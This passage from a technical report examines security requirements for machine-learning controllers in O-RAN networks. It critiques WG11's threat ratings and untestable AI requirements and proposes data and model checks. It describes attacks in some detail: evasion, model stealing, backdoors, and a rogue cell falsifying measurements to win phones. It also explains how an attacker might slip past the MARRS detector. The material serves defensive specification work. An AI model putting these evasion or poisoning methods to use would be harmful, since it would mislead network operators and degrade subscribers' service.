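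The groups also overlap. Four entries, under evasion, input manipulation, model stealing and transfer learning, describe inputs that an attacker crafts to mislead a model. WG11 rates the evasion entry High and the other three Medium, so an operator that worked through the High risks first could treat the same attack as urgent or not, depending on which entry it consulted.

WG11 classifies the threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme whose letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Of the 37 AI entries, 24 involve tampering, 17 information disclosure and 3 denial of service. Seven entries fall into two classes, and none involves spoofing, repudiation or elevation of privilege.

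These classes suit attacks in which someone changes or reads data without permission, but they fit less well when the attacker only behaves oddly. In Habler and colleagues' scenario, a phone's owner uses the phone's radio behaviour to mislead traffic steering. The base station would measure and report that behaviour accurately, so nobody would have tampered with a record. WG11 also leaves phones out of its analysis. The entry on evasion comes closest, because WG11 lists the source of the input data among the weaknesses that evasion exploits.

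WG11 also assumes that administrators are trustworthy and trained to manage the system securely, but Gajjar and colleagues' attack starts with an administrator's mistake over permissions. WG11 evidently expects mistakes, since it lists misconfiguration as a weakness in some of its O-Cloud entries, though not for any of the AI threats.

### What the risk ratings are worth

WG11 scores severity and likelihood from 1 (Low) to 3 (High) and multiplies them:

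risk = severity × likelihood

Multiplying severity by likelihood gives a risk score, where 1 or 2 is Low, 3 or 4 is Medium, and 6 or 9 is High. All 37 AI entries have High severity, so their ratings depend only on likelihood. Seventeen have Medium likelihood and score 6, a High risk, while the other 20 have Low likelihood and score 3, a Medium risk.

The uniform severity score is hard to justify. For integrity, WG11 defines High severity as a complete change in normal system functioning, and Medium as a change in some functions or outputs. An attack on one slice-sharing xApp may fit the Medium definition better, since the other slices and the rest of the base station keep working. WG11 acknowledges that severity varies strongly with use case and deployment, and advises operators to do their own analysis.

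The likelihood scores do not follow WG11's definitions closely either. Under those definitions, likelihood is High if someone can launch the attack from the internet, Medium if the attacker needs direct access to the target, and Low if the attacker needs administrative privileges. For most AI entries, WG11 cites the skill required instead. An attack that "needs sophistication" scores Medium, and one that "needs high sophistication" scores Low, but WG11 defines neither phrase. It also names every kind of attacker as a possible source of these threats, including the "script kiddies" (unskilled attackers with ready-made tools) whom it excludes from physical attacks.

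WG11 assumes zero trust, meaning that an attacker may already be inside the network, so it sets Medium as the minimum likelihood. It does not apply this minimum to the AI entries. Doing so would raise 20 of the ratings and make all 37 entries High risks, and the ratings would no longer help an operator decide what to address first.

The experiments support a higher likelihood score for at least one entry, T-AIML-ME-03, in which an attacker steals a model and uses it to prepare evasion attacks. WG11 scores its likelihood Low because of the skill required, but Gajjar and colleagues' malicious xApp closely copied its target from what it could observe, so getting inside the platform was probably the harder part. WG11 also gives most backdoor entries a Low score, which is easier to defend because Lacava and colleagues' attacker had to control the model's training.

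### Evasion, altered parameters and bad outputs

Three entries show how close the threat model comes to something a specification could require. WG11 rates all three as High risks because each has High severity and Medium likelihood.

| | T-AIML-EV-01 | T-AIML-MP-01 | T-AIML-OI-01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Grey-box based Data Evasion | Model Parameter Poisoning | Denial of Service Impacting Output Integrity |
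| Attack | Tampering with inputs while the model is in use | Altering the parameters file of a trained model | Making the model's output incorrect or out of range |
| STRIDE class | Tampering | Tampering | Denial of service |
| Property harmed | Integrity | Integrity | Availability |
| Weaknesses | Input interfaces; sources of input data | Poor access control, monitoring and logging; no control for poisoning | Data sources; training database; storage and transfer of models |
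| Assets affected | Stored xApp and E2 data; training and test data; the model; software of both RICs | The model; its predictions; xApps and rApps | Training and test data; the model; its predictions; A1 policies; E2 data; software of both RICs |

WG11's entry on evasion is short and rather confused. It describes tampering with the input to an AI application on either RIC, then gives the model's gradient as an example. A gradient measures how a model's output would change if its inputs changed. An attacker can use it to choose an effective disturbance, but it is not itself an input. The entry's title does not fit Gajjar and colleagues' black-box attack either, because "grey-box" means that the attacker knows something about the model. WG11 gives two possible consequences: the AI system grants access to unauthorised users, or it draws incorrect conclusions. Only the second is relevant to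 an xApp that divides a cell.

For each threat, WG11 also marks which of its security principles help to counter it. It marks ten for evasion, including authentication, access control, cryptography, isolation and secure updates. Most of these make it harder for an attacker to reach the model's inputs, and none specifies how the model should behave once someone has altered them. WG11's "robustness" principle, which it does not link to any of the AI threats, concerns reliable equipment and radio channels, particularly under jamming and denial-of-service attacks. A purchaser who asked a supplier to follow this principle would learn nothing about how well an xApp copes with false KPMs.

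Of the three entries, altered parameters is the easiest to turn into a requirement. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and an attacker who changes the file that holds them changes the model's decisions. If the supplier signs the file and the platform checks the signature before loading it, the platform can detect any change made after signing.

A signature does not protect against a file that was already harmful when it was signed, as Lacava and colleagues' poisoned xApp would be. WG11 covers hidden triggers separately, in T-AIML-MP-04 and T-AIML-SC-03, and rates both Medium. A supplier could therefore fully meet a requirement for model integrity and still deliver a model with a backdoor.

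T-AIML-OI-01 groups outputs that are out of range with outputs that are within range but wrong. In a cell with 50 resource blocks, a division that adds up to 60 is out of range, and a simple check can reject it. The poisoned xApp's allocation of three blocks to the eMBB slice was permitted and would have passed the same check. Detecting that kind of error requires comparing the output with the service the slice is supposed to receive, and the entry does not mention this comparison.

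WG11 bases its High severity rating for this threat on a prolonged interruption, which it defines as one lasting days or weeks. Whether a bad controller could do harm for that long depends on how quickly the operator notices and switches it off. No experiment has measured how quickly operators do this.

### What the requirements cover

The March 2025 update lists eight AI items in a table column headed "Mandatory Requirements". Some of them protect the model and its connections:

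- integrity, confidentiality, authentication and authorisation for models
- authentication and authorisation on the A1 interface

Others concern the data:

- secure sourcing, sanitisation and transformation of data, where sanitisation usually means removing suspect records and transformation means altering inputs before the model uses them
- prevention of data poisoning

The remaining four are techniques for building or training a model:

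- adversarial training, which includes deliberately disturbed inputs in the training data
- differential privacy, which adds controlled noise so that outsiders learn little about any single record
- model splitting, which usually means dividing a model among several places so that none of them holds all of it
- feature selection training, which presumably means choosing the measurements from which the model learns

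The 2026 list keeps these eight and adds six. *Distillation* trains one model, usually smaller, to imitate another. *Ensemble methods* combine the answers of several models. "Model agility via retraining" appears to mean that the supplier or operator can replace a model's learned behaviour when conditions change. *Explainable models* let people see why a model made a decision. *Energy and latency obfuscation* disguises power use and timing, from which an attacker might infer the model's structure. WG11 lists the sixth only as "Robust AI/ML models".

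One of the original eight items changed from "A1 authentication and authorization" in the 2025 list to "AI authentication and authorization" in the 2026 list. The 2025 wording is probably the intended one, because WG11 lists A1 authentication and authorisation among its new requirements elsewhere in the 2025 update, and the 2026 wording largely repeats the item before it. The difference matters to a supplier because A1 is one interface, while "AI" could cover every model in the network.

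The lists also show that a requirement can lag behind the threat it addresses. WG11's threat model already included attacks through energy use and timing in version 5.0, completed in December 2024. The matching requirement is missing from the March 2025 list but appears in the 2026 list.

#### How mandatory are they?

The heading suggests that every item is a "shall" requirement. Taken literally, that would oblige the supplier of each learned xApp to split its model, distil it, combine it with others and make the result explainable, all while the xApp meets its control deadline. This is possible in principle but would make little sense for a small neural network that divides 50 resource blocks. More likely, some items apply only under certain conditions, or WG11 accepts them as alternatives. WG11 states such a condition in another row of the same table, where protection against password attacks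 applies only if a product uses passwords, but it states none in the AI row.

Responsibility for training is also unclear. The threat model assigns duties to the suppliers of hardware, network functions and cloud infrastructure, to administrators, and to those who integrate and test the system. It has no separate role for whoever trains a model or provides the training data. A requirement for adversarial training might fall on the xApp's supplier, but the operator may retrain the model on its own network, especially if the xApp learns online.

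#### General requirements that also apply

Learned xApps also have to meet requirements that WG11 did not write for AI. Vendors have to sign applications and supply a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. APIs have to validate their inputs and give each user only the access it needs. In 2024, WG11 also required the Near-RT RIC to validate what it receives over E2.

These requirements may protect better against the demonstrated attacks than some of the AI items. An operator that enforced minimal access could stop Gajjar and colleagues' attack on the interference xApp even if the model itself had little resistance to it. Input validation on E2 could catch impossible values that arrive over that interface, but it would miss plausible false values and anything a malicious xApp writes into the Shared Data Layer after the check.

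WG11's table also has a row for robust protocol implementation, which requires products to handle unexpected inputs "without functional compromise". This requirement applies to the software that processes protocol messages. That software would accept a well-formed message with a false queue length, which could still cause the model to produce a wrong output.

### The lag in ETSI's edition

A contract or regulation may cite ETSI's edition of the requirements instead of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's own. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications* (2025), published in June as TS 104 104 V9.1.0, reproduces version 9.1 of the O-RAN document. The ALLIANCE had already listed version 11.0 in March, and its document had reached version 14.0 by February 2026.

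The contents list of the ETSI edition has separate clauses for the management layer, both RICs with their applications, the parts of the base station and the O-Cloud, but none of these headings mentions AI. This is only weak evidence that the edition lacks AI requirements, because WG11 groups such requirements with those that apply across the whole architecture. The version number is better evidence. WG11 cites version 11.0 when it summarises its first AI requirements, and the later additions appear in its summary of version 14.0. A purchaser who wants the AI requirements should therefore name the O-RAN version in the contract, because a general reference to "the ETSI specification" could let the supplier follow a text that predates some or all of them.

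### Which requirements have a test?

WG11 reported in March 2025 that it had updated many tests. They covered protocols and APIs, network and software security, the link between the O-RU and O-DU, xApps, application deployment on the O-Cloud, and the end-to-end system. The xApp tests are the most natural place to examine a learned controller, but WG11 does not mention any check on a model, its training data or its response to altered inputs.

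The table sorts the AI requirements by how well they can be tested from WG11's summaries. "Related tests" means WG11 mentions tests for the same kind of mechanism, but not specifically for AI. "Untested" means WG11 mentions no test, but a tester could devise one from the wording. "Unverifiable as worded" means the summary gives no limit or result to test against. The full text of version 14.0 may supply some of the missing details.

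| Requirement | Status | What a tester would do or need |
|---|---|---|
| Model authentication and authorisation | Related tests | Try to use the model without valid permission |
| Model integrity and confidentiality | Untested | Alter the model file, or try to read it without permission |
| A1 (or AI) authentication and authorisation | Related tests | Try to connect without a valid certificate or access token |
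| Secure data sourcing, sanitisation and transformation | Unverifiable as worded | A definition of an acceptable source and a clean record |
| Data poisoning prevention | Unverifiable as worded | The amount of poisoned data and the effect allowed |
| Adversarial training | Unverifiable as worded | The kind and size of disturbance |
| Differential privacy | Unverifiable as worded | A limit on how much one record may influence the result |
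| Model splitting | Unverifiable as worded | The number of parts and who may hold them |
| Feature selection training | Unverifiable as worded | The grounds for including or excluding a measurement |
| Distillation | Unverifiable as worded | What the new model has to preserve or resist |
| Retraining | Unverifiable as worded | The event that triggers it and a deadline |
| Ensemble methods | Unverifiable as worded | The number of models and how much they have to differ |
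| Explainable models | Unverifiable as worded | Who has to understand the explanation, and how accurate it has to be |
| Energy and latency obfuscation | Unverifiable as worded | How much an observer may learn from power use and timing |
| Robust AI/ML models | Unverifiable as worded | Limits on the disturbance and targets for the service |

WG11's model protection item has two rows because its parts differ in status. Each of the other rows matches one item in the 2026 list, so 12 of the 14 items cannot be verified as worded.

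A tester could still confirm that a supplier had used some of these techniques. Training records might show that a model was trained on disturbed inputs, and the software would show whether an xApp ran one model or five, but neither would show that the xApp meets its service targets when someone falsifies its inputs. A requirement that names techniques would favour an xApp that uses all of them, even though it might fail under attack and a simpler xApp with strict limits on its output might cope well.

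"Robust AI/ML models" is the only item on the list that describes a desired property rather than a method, so it is the best candidate for a measurable test. WG11's plans give no sign that such a test is close. Its test work for 2026 supports the new assurance programme, which starts with equipment other than the Near-RT RIC, and its listed initiatives for the year include AI security only as part of preparing for 6G.

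## How can a specification protect the data a controller relies on?

Each measurement a controller relies on should be unaltered in transit, come from an authenticated source, and be true. O-RAN's communications security protects integrity and authenticates the source, but it doesn't ensure that the measurement is true. A specification can't guarantee that either, but it can require checks that make false reports harder to pass off as true and limit the damage they do.

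On E2, the sender uses IPsec to attach a code to each packet, computed from the packet's contents and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the packet if the result differs. The two ends also prove their identities when they set up the connection. TLS, the protocol that secures websites, provides the same protection on interfaces such as A1. Neither protocol checks whether the data was correct when it was sent. If an O-DU has 4 megabytes waiting in a slice's queue but reports 1 megabyte, the code is valid and the Near-RT RIC has authenticated the O-DU, so the slice-sharing xApp acts on the false figure.

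Phones pose the same problem. The network authenticates the subscriber, but this does not establish that the phone's signal reports are accurate. A faulty counter or a software update that changes a unit can also produce false figures, and these can affect a controller's decisions as badly as an attacker's figures would. Checking figures for accuracy would therefore be useful even in a network that nobody attacks.

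### False reports from an authenticated cell

Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues built an attack called APATE (*Rogue Cell*, 2025), in which a cell falsifies its own measurements to attract more phones. The attacker is a company that runs one cell in a network shared by several operators. Such sharing is common, and the researchers cite agreements between Deutsche Telekom and Telefónica in Germany and between Vodafone and Orange in Spain. The company has a reason to cheat if subscribers' home operators pay it for each phone it serves. An intruder who compromised a cell's supply chain could run the same attack in a single operator's network.

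APATE targets the kind of traffic steering that Habler and colleagues analysed, in particular the xApp that forecasts how well each neighbouring cell would serve a phone. The malicious cell tries to inflate its own forecast.

To do so, the attacker trains a substitute forecasting model and sorts its output into poor, average, good and excellent. The attacker then uses HopSkipJump, a published method that needs only a model's final answers, to find changes to the cell's KPMs that raise the predicted category. The researchers write the false report as

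R_adv = R + δ\*, where δ\* = argmax L(Q(R + δ), y)

Here R is the true report, Q is the forecasting model, y is the correct forecast and L measures the forecasting error. The change δ\* makes this error as large as possible. The formula sets no limit on δ, and Aizikovich and colleagues do not report how far the false KPMs were from the true ones, so it is unclear whether a simple range check would have stopped the attack.

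The attacker needs to know how the network steers traffic, but does not need a malicious xApp or write access to the RIC's database, because cells report KPMs in normal operation. The forecasting xApp fits a new model to recent reports each time it makes a prediction. The false KPMs therefore serve as both training data and input, so the attack combines poisoning with evasion.

The researchers connected a simulator with six cells and 50 moving phones to the O-RAN Software Community's Near-RT RIC. The table gives the average number of phones on each cell.

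| Cell | All honest | BS5 malicious | All honest, second scenario | BS1 and BS5 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BS1 | 8.14 | 8.81 | 8.97 | 13.83 |
| BS2 | 4.64 | 4.21 | 4.27 | 3.73 |
| BS3 | 14.01 | 14.31 | 6.82 | 5.55 |
| BS4 | 4.59 | 3.83 | 11.04 | 8.45 |
| BS5 | 4.27 | 10.61 | 4.56 | 11.21 |
| BS6 | 14.34 | 8.21 | 14.34 | 7.23 |

When BS5 alone was malicious, it served about 2.5 times as many phones as before, up from 4.27 to 10.61. Aizikovich and colleagues describe this as a 248.5% greater allocation, but the increase is 148.5%, because 10.61 is 248.5% of 4.27. Most of the extra phones came from BS6. The researchers counted phones but did not measure the service those phones received, so the experiment demonstrates unfair allocation and only suggests harm to subscribers.

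### A detector trained on honest data

The same researchers designed a detector called MARRS, which could run as an xApp. It uses autoencoders, neural networks that compress their input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on genuine reports should rebuild genuine reports well and false ones badly, so a large rebuilding error suggests that a report is false.

MARRS works in four steps.

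1. It collects 11 figures for each cell over a period of time. These include throughput, the number of phones that arrive and leave, and the average and spread of the phones' signal strength.
2. An autoencoder for that cell compresses the figures.
3. MARRS joins the result to the average of the other cells' compressed figures. A second autoencoder uses this combination to rebuild the cell's original 11 figures.
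4. If the error reaches a threshold T, MARRS labels the report untrusted.

Comparing a cell's data with data from other cells helps because a cell's load depends on its neighbours. A sudden improvement in one cell is more suspicious if nothing has changed nearby.

Aizikovich and colleagues trained MARRS on 10,531 records from attack-free simulations. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of malicious windows (short periods of reports) that the detector flagged. The last column can be calculated from the others.

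| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Honest windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 83.7% | 52.2% | 100% | about 20% |
| One-class SVM | 87.1% | 57.8% | 98.5% | about 15% |
| MARRS | 99.2% | 95.8% | 100% | about 1% |

The isolation forest and the one-class SVM are standard methods for finding unusual data. The researchers also compared MARRS with a simpler autoencoder, but those figures look unreliable. They are identical to those reported for MARRS with its smallest training set. They also imply that about 49% of the test windows were malicious, while the figures in the table imply about 18%, even though the paper describes a single test set for all the methods. This may be a copying error.

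A 1% false-alarm rate is good in the laboratory but could be too high for a real network. If an operator checked 1,000 cells that were sending genuine data once a minute, it would get about 600 false alarms an hour. Aizikovich and colleagues therefore also tested rules that raise an alarm only if most or all of the windows in a sequence look suspicious. These rules removed every false alarm in the test, but they delay the response and appear to miss some attacks.

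The researchers trained the autoencoders on honest data alone, but they chose the threshold T to best balance precision and recall, which requires examples of attacks. An operator facing an unfamiliar attack would have no examples of it. If the researchers chose T using the same windows on which they measured performance, the results are also somewhat optimistic.

The tests of MARRS did not include an attacker who knows about the detector. Such an attacker could train a copy of MARRS on honest reports and send only the false reports that the copy accepts. This would be harder than fooling an ordinary autoencoder, because the attacker can't see the other cells' reports and would have to estimate their average. An attacker could also start with small falsehoods and increase them slowly, so that the detector learns to treat them as normal when the operator retrains it.

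Knowing the sequence rule would also help an attacker. If an alarm requires three suspicious windows out of five, the attacker might falsify only two, although overlapping windows make this harder because one false report can affect several of them. An attacker could also send extreme reports from one cell, which might make its honest neighbours look suspicious until the operator loosens the threshold. In a six-cell network, each cell contributes one fifth of the average that MARRS uses to judge any other cell.

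### Checking a report against physics

Some false reports are detectable without machine learning because they describe something impossible. Suppose a cell has a 100 MHz carrier and reports that it is delivering 900 Mbit/s while using 20% of its resource blocks. It would then be using 20 MHz, and its spectral efficiency, the data rate per unit of bandwidth, would be

900 Mbit/s ÷ 20 MHz = 45 bit/s/Hz

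The maximum depends on the modulation and the number of layers, which are separate data streams that the antennas send at the same time on the same frequencies. 256-QAM carries 8 bits per symbol, so four layers carry 32. Error correction reduces this to roughly 30 bit/s/Hz, so the check rejects the report.

However, a more careful attacker would claim a load of 40%. The implied efficiency would then be 22.5 bit/s/Hz, which is possible, so the report would pass. If the true load were 90%, the attacker would still have hidden more than half of it.

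The check can be stricter if it accounts for the phones' signal quality. If the phones can receive only two layers of 64-QAM, which carries 6 bits per symbol, the limit is 12 bit/s/Hz even before error correction.

| Load the cell reports | Implied efficiency (bit/s/Hz) | Limit of 30 | Limit of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | Reject | Reject |
| 40% | 22.5 | Accept | Reject |
| 75% | 12 | Accept | Accept, just |
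| 90% (true) | 10 | Accept | Accept |

Under the general limit, the attacker has to report a load of at least 30%, and under the stricter one, at least 75%. The check therefore limits how far a cell's reported load can be from its true load, although it does not establish what the true load is. This helps controller designers because it also bounds the error the controller has to tolerate.

The stricter limit is reliable only if the signal quality comes from a trustworthy source, because the attacker may be able to falsify that figure too. Limits must also match the equipment, since some base stations send separate streams to several phones on the same resource blocks and can legitimately exceed 30 bit/s/Hz. Throughput and load must cover the same period, or a cell reporting accurate data could fail the check because its traffic changed between the two measurements.

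### Why 3GPP left poisoning to suppliers

Standards bodies have known about false training data for several years but have been reluctant to set requirements. The Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group of the Quad, a partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, published the *Open RAN Security Report* in 2023. According to the report, there were no known established best practices for comprehensively securing models against poisoning. It rated the risk from poisoned training data High for rApps and the Non-RT RIC, and Medium for xApps and the Near-RT RIC, probably because it treated central components as more critical than those serving a limited area. The report's laboratory tests covered only the link between the O-RU and the O-DU, so they did not test either rating.

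The Quad group pointed to work then under way at 3GPP. The *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022), 3GPP's TR 33.877, examined three uses of AI in the RAN: saving energy, balancing load and managing moves between cells. The November 2022 draft has two key issues, one on user privacy and one on poisoning. According to the draft, attackers may control some of the phones or base stations that supply data, and could cause outages or poor performance.

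Under potential security requirements for poisoning, however, the draft has only "N/A". According to a note, the draft leaves countermeasures to the implementation because the effect of poisoning depends on the algorithm, and one use case may have several algorithms. The draft also suggests that attackers may be unable to tell whether their attack is working. APATE is a counterexample, because a malicious cell can count the phones that arrive.

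The November draft contained no solutions or conclusions. 3GPP's security group sent a later version to the June 2023 plenary for information and approval, and 3GPP approved the report as version 18.0.0 that month. 3GPP's catalogue lists no specification derived from the study, but this is only weak evidence that nothing followed, since 3GPP could have amended an existing specification instead. The study is a technical report, so it could not bind suppliers by itself.

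A more recent 3GPP study on AI security, opened in August 2025 with an empty outline, appears to concern the core network instead (3GPP, 2025). 3GPP seems to have no current security study devoted to AI in the RAN, although one could be hidden among its many working documents. Other bodies' work is more general. ETSI has a technical report, *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025). At the IETF, the internet standards body, an individual contributor's draft, *AI/ML security privacy implications* (2025), discusses which issues may need further protocol work.

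3GPP's reason for leaving poisoning to suppliers is good for defences inside a model but much weaker for checks on data, because a report that a cell delivered 45 bit/s/Hz over four layers must be false whichever algorithm uses it. ETSI's 2024 *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* makes a similar distinction between poisoning defences that strengthen the model and those that do not depend on it. A specification could require model-independent checks on data and leave suppliers free to choose their algorithms.

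### What a data clause could require

WG11's existing items on secure data sourcing and poisoning prevention don't define a result that a tester could check. The table lists five suggested provisions that do.

| Subject | Possible requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Each training set shall carry a signed record of its sources, collection period and processing | Change one measurement and confirm that the training platform rejects the set |
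| Value limits | The platform shall check each KPM against limits for that cell's configuration before a controller uses it | Send values just inside and just outside each limit |
| Cross-checks | The platform shall compare KPMs that affect control decisions with a source under separate control, where one exists | Falsify one source and record the largest error that passes |
| Quarantine | New data shall not change a deployed model until the required checks are complete | Insert false records and confirm that the model stays the same |
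| Federated updates | The platform shall limit how far one participant can change a shared model | Send an extreme update and measure the change |

A record of where data came from is mainly useful after something goes wrong. If an operator discovers in June that a cell has falsified its reports since March, it can use the record to find every model trained on them and retrain those models without the bad data. The record does not show that the measurements were true. It also offers little protection against a dishonest trainer, who could sign poisoned data, as the supplier of a backdoored xApp might.

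*Value limits* need little enough computation to run on every report, even in a 10-millisecond control loop. The platform should apply them when the controller reads a value, because another application might have changed the stored value since an earlier check. The requirement also has to specify what happens after a rejection. If the controller keeps the last accepted value, an attacker could send a favourable report and then keep it in use by sending a series of impossible ones. A safer rule would let the old value expire after a fixed time and then return the cell to a conservative default.

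*Cross-checks* work only if the sources are independent. An O-DU's throughput should roughly match the data the O-CU sent it, minus whatever is still queued. This comparison is useful when different companies control the two units, but a malicious operator that runs both could make the figures agree. In that case, the home operator's core network may offer a better check because it also handles the subscriber's data. Its figures would probably arrive too late for an xApp, but they could support a daily audit.

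The operator could also compare the service a model predicts for phones moved to a cell with the service they get. APATE makes a cell look better than it is, so phones that move there should often get worse service than predicted. The operator should investigate any cell whose forecasts are repeatedly too optimistic. This method needs a measure of service that the cell does not control, and it detects the fraud only after some phones have moved.

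*Quarantine* means holding new measurements apart from the training set until the operator has checked them, so that false data is less likely to become part of a model. Ericsson's *Securing an open AI driven mobile network* argues that attacks such as poisoning are hard to detect because models change with training and new data. The operator should therefore also compare new data with a fixed reference set. If it compares each batch only with the previous one, a slow change might never look large enough to cause concern.

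Quarantine conflicts with continuous online learning. An xApp like the one by Barker and colleagues would lose much of its ability to adapt quickly with even an hour's delay. A specification could allow an exception if the operator can restore an earlier copy of the model, but the network would remain exposed until someone noticed the problem.

*Federated learning* needs a separate provision because the operator may never see the training data. In this method, each participant trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. A common way to combine them is to take the average. Suppose nine honest participants each want to raise a parameter by 1, while a malicious one sends −19. The average is

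(9 × 1 − 19) ÷ 10 = −1

One participant out of ten has reversed the direction of learning. If the server limits every change to between −1 and 1, the average becomes 0.8. Using the median instead gives 1. Neither method stops a large group of malicious participants, and the median can also suppress a useful change from a cell with unusual traffic.

### When privacy prevents inspection

These checks require someone to read the data, while privacy techniques try to reveal as little of it as possible. *Research Report on Data Privacy-Preserving Techniques for O-RAN* (Adharapurapu, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines several such techniques. Its authors, from Rakuten, Nokia and Qualcomm, contributed it to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's research group, but it represents their own views and sets no requirements. They expect the techniques to be considered for standardisation once mature.

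Privacy is a serious concern because measurements without names can still identify people. Someone could match a phone's movements and habits with a known home and workplace. Records of the data's origin increase this risk if they keep the time and cell for every measurement.

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. It handles addition and multiplication well, but a plausibility check also needs comparisons, such as whether efficiency exceeds 30, and these usually require approximations or long calculations. Long calculations require refreshing the encrypted data, which Adharapurapu and colleagues report takes hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds. That could use up an xApp's entire time limit, so encrypted checks are more realistic for rApps and training data.

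*Secure multi-party computation*, in which several parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs, has a similar problem with comparisons. Both techniques can include proofs or checks that everyone performed the calculation correctly, but these do not establish that the inputs were true. A malicious cell could follow the protocol and still submit a false load figure.

*Differential privacy*, the noise-adding technique on WG11's list of AI requirements, has an exact definition. For two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in a single record, a method K has to satisfy

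Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

for every set of possible results S. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. Adharapurapu and colleagues warn that the noise can increase false alarms in anomaly detection, and the earlier example illustrates how. A cell that honestly reports 900 Mbit/s at 35% load has a plausible efficiency of 25.7 bit/s/Hz. If noise lowers the load to 23%, the figure rises to 39.1 and the check rejects it. Noise of the same size in the other direction would raise a false load of 20% to 32%, and the impossible report would pass.

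Federated learning keeps the raw data with its owners, which protects privacy but prevents central inspection. Adharapurapu and colleagues suggest checking that participants send only model changes and that the shared model performs about as well as one trained on the raw data. They do not mention a check for poisoned updates in their section on federated learning. Secure aggregation makes such a check harder because the server sees only the combined result. Differentially private training, by contrast, usually limits the size of each contribution before adding noise, which also limits a malicious participant's influence.

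The report's remaining technique is to convert measurements into images and keep the conversion method secret. Adharapurapu and colleagues claim that recipients could not then recover the sensitive information. That seems too optimistic, at least for their example, which scales each numerical column linearly into pixel values. Anyone who knew two different original values in a column and their pixel values could work out the scale and recover the rest of the column.

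For a single operator, the simplest solution is to check the readable data inside its own systems, then apply privacy techniques before giving the data to a third-party application. A specification could require that order and set a date for deleting the readable copy.

Shared networks are harder because operators may be unwilling to show each other their raw data. They could agree to exchange a few readable KPMs, such as load and throughput, which are enough for the plausibility check but reveal how busy each company's cells are. They could instead run the checks in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. The operators would then have to trust the hardware and the software running in that environment.

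## What should a specification require of the AI model?

Accurate measurements are of little use if the wrong model is running or the right one makes bad decisions. A specification can require signatures, records and version numbers, which software suppliers have used for years, to make sure that the right model is running. It is harder to make sure that the model makes good decisions under attack. WG11 lists techniques for this, but researchers have broken one of them, and the others work only within limits that the list does not state. A specification should therefore prescribe methods for protecting the model file, but for the model's behaviour it should set the results that the model must achieve under attack.

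### Signing more than the weights

To sign the file that holds a model's parameters, or weights, the supplier computes a hash of the file and signs the hash with a private key. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. Before loading the model, the platform computes the hash again and uses the supplier's public key to check the signature.

The general baseline for such measures is ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026), European Standard EN 304 223. It grew out of a technical specification with the same title, TS 104 223 (ETSI, 2025), which requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share with others. A hash alone is weaker than a signature, because an intruder who can replace a model on a download server can often replace the hash beside it, but cannot forge a signature without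 the supplier's key.

WG11 requires vendors to sign their applications, but this protects the model only if the weights are in the signed package. The R1 documents of July 2026 prepare for storing models separately, and an operator that retrains an xApp produces weights that the vendor has not signed. The specification should therefore require a signature on the model itself and state who signs it after retraining.

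It should also cover settings outside the weights, such as the input scaling and the list of permitted actions. Suppose the slice-sharing xApp divides each queue length by 10 megabytes to scale it to between 0 and 1. Someone who changes the 10 to 100 makes every queue look a tenth of its true length without changing the weights. The list of permitted actions is just as sensitive. If the model chooses "division 7" and an intruder has rewritten division 7, the wrong slice gets the blocks.

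One possible wording is "The platform shall refuse to load a model unless a valid signature covers its weights, input processing and list of actions." A tester would change one value in each of the three in turn and confirm that the platform refuses the model each time. The platform checks the signature when it loads the model, so the check uses none of the time the xApp has for decisions.

### A bill of materials that lists the model

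WG11 requires a software bill of materials. If this covers only code, it may list the machine-learning library an xApp uses but not the model the xApp runs or where that model came from. A useful entry for a model would contain the following.

| Entry | What an operator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Identifier and hash | Find every site that runs the model |
| Parent model, if any | Find models that may have inherited a fault |
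| Reference to the training data record | Find models trained on data that later proves false |
| Training code, settings and random seed | Repeat the training |
| Input processing and action list | Detect changes outside the weights |
| Tests passed, with their limits | Judge whether the tests match the intended network |

ETSI's baseline supports much of this. It requires developers to keep an audit trail covering the operation and life cycle of models and datasets, and it requires developers, operators and those who control the data to keep an inventory of their assets. It is less firm about the bill of materials. TS 104 223 lists guidance on this from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, as a normative reference, but EN 304 223 lists it only as an informative one. An O-RAN specification should therefore define the model entry in the bill of materials itself, rather than rely on ETSI's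 reference.

Records alone do not stop a dishonest trainer, such as the attacker Lacava and colleagues describe, who could put clean code in the records and run different code. Comparing the delivered model with an honestly trained copy on ordinary inputs would probably not reveal the backdoor either.

It would be better for an independent party to use the records to repeat the training, and for the operator to install the resulting model. If the attacker tampered only with the original training run, the rebuilt model has no backdoor, and nobody needs to find the trigger. However, any poison in the recorded data will also affect the rebuilt model. Rebuilding also requires the supplier to reveal its data and code, at least to a trusted laboratory, and many suppliers would refuse. Requiring this seems reasonable for controllers that serve many cells but excessive for a small trial.

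### Storage and rollback

A stored model needs protection from unauthorized changes and copying. Only the training system should be able to write to the store, and the RICs should only read from it. ETSI requires "proportionate protections" against copying where weights could be confidential. It also requires developers who offer a model to outsiders over an API to control attacks made through it, for example by limiting the rate of access. A rate limit would not have stopped Gajjar and colleagues' malicious application, which sent no queries and only observed the target as it ran. On a RIC, it matters more to restrict who can read both a model's inputs and its outputs.

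ETSI's rule on training data fits O-RAN less well. EN 304 223 allows training data from non-public sources only in the training and development environments. An online learner such as Barker and colleagues' xApp trains on the network it controls, so its training environment is the live network. An O-RAN specification would have to forbid such learners, exempt them, or require the operator to use separate copies of the model for learning and for controlling the network. Separate copies seem best because they let the operator test what the model has learned before it affects customers.

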